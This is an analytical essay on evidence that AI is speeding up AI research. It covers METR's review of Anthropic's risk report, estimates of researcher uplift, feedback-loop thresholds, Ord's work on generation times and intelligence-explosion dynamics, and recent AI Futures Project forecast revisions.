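METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure, so the figure is hard to evaluate. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, the acceleration has come mostly from people working with AI.

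But training compute is only part of the compute a company uses. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that before a final training run, companies also use compute for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, and models they never release. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute accounts for much of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them.

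The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

If AI doubles research labour, progress becomes 2<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by another factor of 2<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 1.37, making it twice as fast overall. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share of the acceleration, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

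Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its accounts. A company can't always get more chips, and taking them away from customers is expensive. If research compute grew no faster than before, it can't explain the acceleration any better than training compute can. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI in a sense caused the acceleration, since it made the extra compute worth buying. But a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would get only the smaller share of the acceleration that didn't come from extra compute, and the case for a software explosion depends on what such a laboratory could do.

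METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and no strong diminishing returns, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. This is meaningful evidence that the self-improvement loop is not about to stall, but only while compute keeps growing.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's estimates of the speedup from AI rose during 2026. In April, it wrote that the speedup was "well short of" a sustained doubling and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In August, it wrote in the public version of a risk report that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

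The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the factor plausibly did exceed two overall. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

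METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or *expects* overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

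Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't necessarily follow from METR's numbers. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR also used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which may differ from the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. Anthropic's statement therefore adds little to the evidence on how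 fast its research was going in November, though it is better evidence of the company's own forecasts.

### What the companies count

The figures that companies publish about their own work fall well short of measuring the loop:

- **Lines of code.** Favaro and Clark of Anthropic report that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. They call this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity.
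- **Research decisions.** Chan and colleagues cite the same article for evidence that AI can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which next steps in a project are worth taking. This bears on research judgement, but choosing a good next step is easier than planning a project.
- **Supervision.** Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for the share of research and development that AI completes on its own with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.
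- **Use.** OpenAI reports using AI in practically every part of the company, including for training and evaluating future models. Google reports using it in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas, to varying degrees.

Of these, the rise from 1% to 26% comes closest to measuring automation, but it doesn't measure speed. If AI had made that 26% of the work instant and done nothing for the rest, research would be only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. AI clearly helps with the other 74% too, but the figure doesn't show by how much. The 26% may also include work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI. The statements from OpenAI and Google show how many activities now involve AI, which is compatible with a large speed-up or almost none.

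### From eight times the code to research output

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what an eightfold rise in code would imply for research, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. He defines *researcher uplift* as the speedup in everything researchers do that would be as useful as the AI.

Suppose that before AI, researchers spent a share f of their time coding, and that their code output then rose by a factor M while AI gave no help with anything else. In the simplest model, where the elasticity of substitution σ between code and other work is 1,

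uplift = M<sup>f</sup>.

If coding took half their time, eight times the code gives 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8 times the research. For any other σ, let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Then

uplift = [f × g<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − f)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>, and M = g<sup>σ</sup> ÷ uplift<sup>σ−1</sup>.

For example, if σ is 2 and g is 4.8, the uplift is 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 = 2.9, and code output rises by a factor of 4.8² ÷ 2.9, or about eight.

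| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers produce eight times as much code only because coding has become extremely fast, which frees most of their time for the other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce that much. Kwa thinks the top row is implausible because it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

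This result depends on a line of code still being worth as much as it was in 2024, and Kwa gives several reasons to doubt that it is.

AI may speed up routine code more than important code. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. METR has a little evidence on this from a trial in early 2025, in which ten developers each completed some tasks with AI and some without. Their code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long on the tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for the central value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's increase from eightfold to 4.4-fold, and the uplift would be about two. But longer code can't explain the whole increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it still tripled over the next two quarters.

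People also write code with AI that they would never have written by hand, some of it barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include writing a program to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a whole statistical method for a single check. People may also write code because it has become more fun, in which case how they spend their time is a poor guide to what is valuable.

These discounts multiply, so if AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, and half of what remains after correcting for that contributes nothing to research, the useful increase is only about 2.2-fold. Under the simplest model, that gives an uplift of 1.5. Kwa thinks the true figure is probably over two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. This seems a fair reading of the data, but it depends on a guess about how much of the new code matters, which Anthropic could check far better than anyone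 outside the company.

Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 would make software progress only 2.8<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.8 times as fast if research compute stayed on its previous trend. Doubling the speed would require an uplift of about 3.5. This explains how Anthropic could write in spring 2026 that it was well short of a doubling even though its engineers were merging several times as much code as before.

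### Asking people, and running trials

Another way to measure uplift is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), engineers and researchers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. They said it had multiplied their speed by 3. METR expected the gain in speed to be larger, because some of the tasks people do faster with AI weren't worth much. On one question, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates, which is one reason METR thinks the others may be too high.

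In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI made them four times as productive, according to Kwa. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward reading of that number, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI if its employees got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. Cotra reports that by November some staff were informally estimating a gain of about 12 times with the company's internal models.

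In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) already thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them.

METR's scepticism draws on its 2025 trial, which randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. This is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but not a good estimate of what AI does now, because the developers used models from early 2025 and some had little experience with them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described newer data in which more recent models appeared to speed developers up.

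By then METR could no longer run the trial properly, because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Its later comparison of Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 avoids this problem by giving everyone a model. But this method measures only the gain from one model to the next, so finding the total uplift also requires measuring the uplift from the older model.

Cotra instead infers the labour uplift from METR's estimate that overall progress has doubled. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If both used to contribute equally and training compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, and experiment compute also keeps growing as before, the labour uplift must be the square of the software speedup,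 or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift may now need to be about ten times.

An uplift of ten is close to the 12 that some Anthropic staff report, but four times Kwa's central estimate from a few months earlier. Better models may explain part of the gap, and Tadepalli's argument could explain more. Cotra squares the figure because research compute doesn't rise with labour. If Anthropic added compute in proportion, an uplift of two or three would be enough at the start. The low estimates of uplift are therefore easier to reconcile with the high estimate of progress if research compute accounts for much of that progress.

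### The calibration of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues based their calibration on a short calculation. They put the threshold at about 15% more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the gain at about 9%.

The loop has two links: better software raises capability, and higher capability makes research more productive. Suppose that each 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency, which is one unit of its natural logarithm, adds 6.5 points to the index. Suppose also that, without help from AI, a doubling of efficiency halves the percentage rate of further progress. The loop then sustains an acceleration if

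(gain in research productivity per point) × 6.5 > 1,

so each point has to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For the estimate, Cunningham and colleagues use the reported uplift among AI engineers. A fourfold uplift over a rise of 16 points comes to

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% a point. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives the loop a strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

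Almost every input to this calculation is weak:

- The uplift is self-reported, and the 2025 trial shows how wrong such reports can be.
- It describes what engineers produce, but the condition concerns the pace of algorithmic progress, which also depends on compute.
- It is an average since coding agents appeared, while the condition depends on the gain from the *next* point. Cunningham and colleagues think there is ample evidence that this has been rising.
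- A point on the index may not represent the same gain in research ability at every level, especially as benchmarks approach their maximum scores.
- Nobody outside the companies knows how fast their software efficiency grows, so the number of points that a given gain in efficiency adds is also uncertain.
- The threshold depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. If a doubling of efficiency cut the rate of further progress by 29% instead of half, the threshold would be about 8%, and the present estimate would already exceed it.

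The table shows how much the choice of uplift matters. The last column uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that AI doesn't increase research compute.

| Uplift over 16 points | Gain per point if research rises equally | Gain per point if compute also matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| 2.8 | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| 12 | 15.5% | 8.5% |

Only the bottom row reaches 15%, and only if compute doesn't matter. Even that figure is too high, because Anthropic's staff reported twelvefold gains from later models, which had presumably improved by more than 16 points. On these figures the loop was still below the threshold in 2026, but the table doesn't account for errors in the threshold itself, which could be just as large.

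Cunningham and colleagues would most like companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running models. Anthropic showed METR some data of this kind, including estimates of algorithmic progress, and then redacted it.

### Twice as fast and still below the threshold

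METR's estimate and this calibration describe different situations, so they don't necessarily conflict. METR compared the pace of progress before and after October 2025 at a company that kept adding people and compute. The calibration is about what would happen if the company stopped adding them.

Suppose that, without AI, growth in staff and compute would double software efficiency every nine months. Once it has settled, a loop with a strength of 0.56 multiplies this pace by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, so efficiency doubles about every four months. Uranium below criticality multiplies an outside supply of neutrons in the same way. If the company then freezes its staff and compute, progress slows, though much less than it would without AI.

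| | Months per doubling while inputs grow | First doubling after the freeze | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 9 | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| Loop strength 0.56 | 4 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

The closeness of 2.3 to METR's estimate of two is partly coincidence, because METR measured capability scores, which also depend on training compute, and a loop takes time to settle at its new pace. But the example shows that a loop that can't sustain itself can easily produce a doubling.

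If the loop's strength stays constant below 1, the pace of progress rises once and then levels off, as long as staff and compute keep growing at the same rate as before. A single average for the year since October 2025 can't show whether Anthropic's pace was levelling off or still rising. The loop can also get stronger while staying below 1. At a strength of 0.8, it would eventually make progress five times as fast as without AI, but a company that froze its staff and compute would still slow down.

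## The length of each cycle and the speed of takeoff

The growth equation treats AI research as a continuous flow, in which even the smallest improvement immediately helps to find the next one. Real improvements arrive in steps, because a better model can't do research until its training ends, and nothing can run on a new chip until a factory has made it. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) works out how much difference this makes. It focuses on the *generation time*, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which matters for AI much as it does for neutrons in a reactor.

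### How an equation reaches infinity

In the equation dA/dt = cA<sup>p</sup>, A grows exponentially if p is 1 and becomes infinite in a finite time if p is above 1.

The worked example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 has a p of 1.39. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months.

The first nine take about 17 months, and all the others fit into the remaining two.

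Ord treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop describing the real process at some earlier point. It could still describe the process well until then. Exponential growth can't continue forever either, but it describes the early stages of many processes well.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential yet remain finite at every date. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log(A), which could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number rises, because they learn from one another. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation to those with p above 1. He found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

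Only a narrow range of continuous equations produces this kind of growth, but very fast growth normally takes this form in a loop that moves in steps.

### Ord's theorem

Suppose A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A² to it. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one unit of time. In the stepped version, A grows extremely fast (1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442) but is still finite after any finite number of steps. If every step takes at least a day, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period, so A can't become infinite in that time.

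Infinite growth therefore requires cycles that keep getting shorter. Let T<sub>n</sub> be the length of the nth cycle and ΔA<sub>n</sub> the amount that it adds to A. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … is finite, and ΔA<sub>1</sub> + ΔA<sub>2</sub> + ΔA<sub>3</sub> + … is infinite.

For A to pass every level by some finite date, the cycles must shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains must add up to infinity. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total. If both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date, and their gains carry A past every level.

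Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. Ord compares two loops, which are easier to picture if the first cycle of each takes a year:

- In one loop, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. The cycle times 1, ½, ⅓ and so on add up to infinity, so A never becomes infinite. But if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four cycles, which take just over two years.
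- In the other, the nth cycle takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/n. These cycle times have a finite total, so A does become infinite, but only after about 100 years. In the first seven years it completes about 760 cycles and gains about 7.2.

Whether growth would become infinite in theory is therefore a very poor guide to its speed in practice. The theorem is more useful for showing that a model's most extreme predictions depend on cycle times that shrink towards zero.

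### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After four years, computers are infinitely fast.

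Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, however quickly the researchers think, because factories still have to make the chips. The table gives computing speed as a multiple of its starting value, counting only completed doublings.

| Years since the start | Doubling every two years | AI researchers, no minimum | AI researchers, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
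| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

The minimum cycle length makes no difference for the first 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, so growth is exponential at eight times the original pace. A thousandfold gain comes 15 months later than it would without the minimum, and a millionfold gain nearly four years later.

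The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double every cycle for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the sum of the cycle times is infinite. If it is n² times as fast and the first cycle takes two years, all the cycles together take about 3.3 years. Speed needs to grow only slightly faster than n, since a factor of n log(n) is still too small but n(log n)² is enough.

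Ord regards all this as instructive but impractical. Each doubling of computing speed has needed more researchers and more capital than the last, chips have physical limits, and starting production of each new generation takes time.

### The phases of an explosion

A minimum generation time would divide an intelligence explosion into phases. In the version Ord finds plausible, each cycle multiplies capability by a constant factor:

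1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and generation times fall towards machine speed. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a stop.

An equation that ends in infinity could fit the data very well while generation times are falling, but it would fail once they stopped falling.

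Growth returns to exponential only if each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor. If each cycle instead multiplied capability by more than the one before, the growth rate would keep rising even with generation times at their minimum, though the minimum would still prevent capability from becoming infinite in a finite time.

### How long real cycles take

Ord puts the feedback loops that could contribute to AI progress anywhere between seconds and decades.

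| What AI improves | Time for one cycle |
|---|---|
| The program around a model | Seconds to hours |
| Post-training | Usually less than a full training run |
| A model trained from scratch | About three months, plus research time |
| The supply of chips, through new factories | Years |
| The technology for printing chips | Decades |

The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80 cycles in two weeks, or about one every four hours.

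Post-training may be the most important intermediate case. It changes the model itself but starts from an existing one, so a company can repeat it without paying for another full training run. Ord suggests governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for post-training by reinforcement learning.

A company runs several of these loops at once, and the length of a takeoff determines which have time to contribute. Six months is enough for thousands of changes to the programs around a model and about two full training runs of today's length, but not for building a new chip factory.

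### Does retraining block an explosion?

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) concludes that three-month training runs would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent one, because better software can also shorten the runs. If researchers double the efficiency of training, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time.

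Davidson's central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times (possibly as few as two or more than ten) before software progress became twice as fast. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, the training run must also take half as long, which requires one more doubling of efficiency. The pace therefore doubles after every six doublings instead of every five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has the largest effect on the most extreme scenarios. For example, if a single doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

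This argument assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. If efficiency doubles six times for each halving of the cycle, the software would be about 700 times as efficient by the time a 90-day run had shrunk to a month, and more than four million times as efficient by the time it had shrunk to a week. If runs can't get much shorter than a month, that minimum would start to slow the explosion fairly early, but if they can shrink to a few days, other limits on software might well take effect first.

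Forethought also ran a simple simulation in which full automation arrives suddenly. It begins just after the first AI system able to do all AI research finishes a 100-day training run, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. Training compute is split equally between finding better algorithms and continuous retraining. The table shows the number of months before capability becomes infinite in the model.

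| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first training run took 100 days, retraining roughly triples the time, because research has sped up tenfold while training runs take as long as before. If AI takes over research gradually, companies will probably shorten their runs along the way, and retraining will add closer to 20%.

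Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months, with two exceptions. Training runs might already take a month or less by the time AI automates research, or companies might make large gains without retraining, for example by running models more efficiently or improving their post-training.

Both exceptions look more plausible than they did in March 2025. The simulation assumes that the first such AI takes 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. If a model able to automate AI research needed only 10<sup>27</sup>, the chips in the simulation could train it in a day. A company might still choose to spend three months training something much larger.

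### What could end an explosion

Ord describes several kinds of ceiling. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. A limited supply of matter and energy sets a lower ceiling. Silicon chips may reach their limit well below what physics allows, and neural networks may reach theirs well below the best possible software. Training data could also hold AI back, because people never write down much of what they know. Finally, an explosion could stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

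Nobody knows how far apart these ceilings are. If a lower one takes effect first, the result could be far less capable than the nearly omniscient system that people sometimes imagine when they assume only the highest ceiling matters for superintelligence. Explosions that start from different systems could then end at different levels.

The simplest equation with a ceiling K is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

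At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, so a company measuring its own progress would have almost no warning of the ceiling. At 50%, the growth rate has fallen by half.

Ord adds that a loop could run out of improvements without producing AGI, because even unlimited computing efficiency might not help current systems do work that no program can score.

### Why a short record can't settle it

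Suppose AI capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, where t is in months. It increases about 1,300-fold in the first year but never becomes infinite. Yet someone who fitted the equation dA/dt = cA<sup>p</sup> to the first three months would find p above 1 and predict that A becomes infinite in finite time.

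Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't show which kind of growth is occurring unless we already know the form of the equation. The conditions for infinite growth concern the whole future of the process, so slow growth now could later become much faster, and fast growth could stop. An elasticity above 1, which Cunningham and colleagues use as the test for self-sustaining acceleration, is some evidence of an explosion but can't confirm it.

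He also recommends tracking whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. Engineers can study generation times before an explosion begins, for instance by finding out how much of a training run must happen in sequence.

A badly chosen measure can become infinite without meaning much. A system that fails at 10% of its tasks completes about ten tasks per failure. At a 1% failure rate it completes about 100, and at zero the number is infinite, even though reliability has only risen from 99% to 100%. METR's *time horizon*, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person, has a similar weakness. It could become infinite for a system that did ordinary computer work perfectly but was still slow to learn anything new.

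### A constant speed-up and a continuing acceleration

A fast takeoff doesn't require any of these extreme forms of growth. Ord considers the possibility that AI makes progress ten times as fast and that the pace then stays constant. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and institutions would have one year to respond to changes instead of ten.

The table compares this with two other cases. The left-hand column gives an amount of progress, measured in the years people would need to make it without AI. The other columns give how many years that progress would take in each case. In the last column, the pace starts at twice the human rate and doubles every year.

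| Progress needed | Constant 2 times | Constant 10 times | 2 times, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 4 | 3.9 |

The constant tenfold speed-up reaches any amount of progress up to nearly 40 years' worth sooner than the accelerating case does. For most practical purposes, the size of the initial jump could therefore matter more than whether r is above or below 1. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to the starting pace in the last column.

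Turning this into a takeoff speed requires knowing how many years of human progress separate AI at human level from AI far beyond it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) attempt an estimate. Their model begins when AI has fully automated AI research and holds the supply of chips constant. It draws three main quantities at random from wide ranges:

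- Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast.
- The returns to research effort, r, are between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Efficiency can improve by between 6 and 16 powers of ten before it reaches its limit.

Training compute and efficiency together had recently been growing about tenfold a year, so the last range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

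These probabilities follow largely from the authors' judgement about the ranges. The ceiling is the weakest part, because they estimated it by asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one author agreed with a critic that the range should be much wider, and that dramatic explosions should therefore get more probability. The paper's assumptions rule out an explosion worth 20 years of progress.

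### Forecasts made before the 2026 evidence

Davidson and Houlden's estimates, Davidson's work on retraining, and two attempts to collect other people's views all date from 2025, before METR's work at Anthropic.

In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, one group of forecasters gave an 8% chance that the rate of AI progress would triple by 2029, and another gave 20%. By November 2026, METR thought that progress at one company had already roughly doubled, and a tripling would not have surprised it. The 8% forecast now looks too low, although the two measures may not match and one company isn't the whole field.

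*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers mentioned compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more difficulty coming up with the ideas.

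People at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both groups have reasons to be biased. One academic said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and some sceptics noted that companies which depend on investors gain from exaggerating. Company researchers had also seen more of the recent progress first-hand, and events in 2026 have so far supported their view that coding ability would lead to research ability.

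Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random. They invited 182 people and found some participants through personal contacts. The interviews also give little guidance on speed, because the interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI builds better AI faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth", which covers both steady growth and acceleration.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

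The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts in both directions.

The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, in large part because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

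Then the forecasts became shorter again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter by August.

METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger change in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7.) That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

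All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as an AI that a company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They used several methods to estimate when it will arrive. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

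| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

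The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these methods rely on data about the same company over the same few months. METR's estimate is also uncertain. The AI-driven part of the speedup would be about 1.2 times if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 2.4 times if progress were three times as fast.

The February date is the least convincing. In the typical run that passes the filter, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's test that November, in which its staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. Lifland and colleagues get later dates when they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors.

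A group that has revised its forecasts by years in both directions within twelve months could easily do so again. But most other forecasters have recently erred in the opposite direction from *AI 2027*, underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's comparison covers progress made largely by people, so it is only indirect evidence about a takeoff.

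The November forecast also implies a very short takeoff in a substantial share of cases. If the superhuman researcher arrived in July 2027 and AI surpassed top experts at nearly everything by the end of December, there would be less than six months between them, enough for at most two consecutive full training runs of three months each. Most of the improvement would have to come from shorter runs, post-training and better programs around the models, or from very large gains in each full run.
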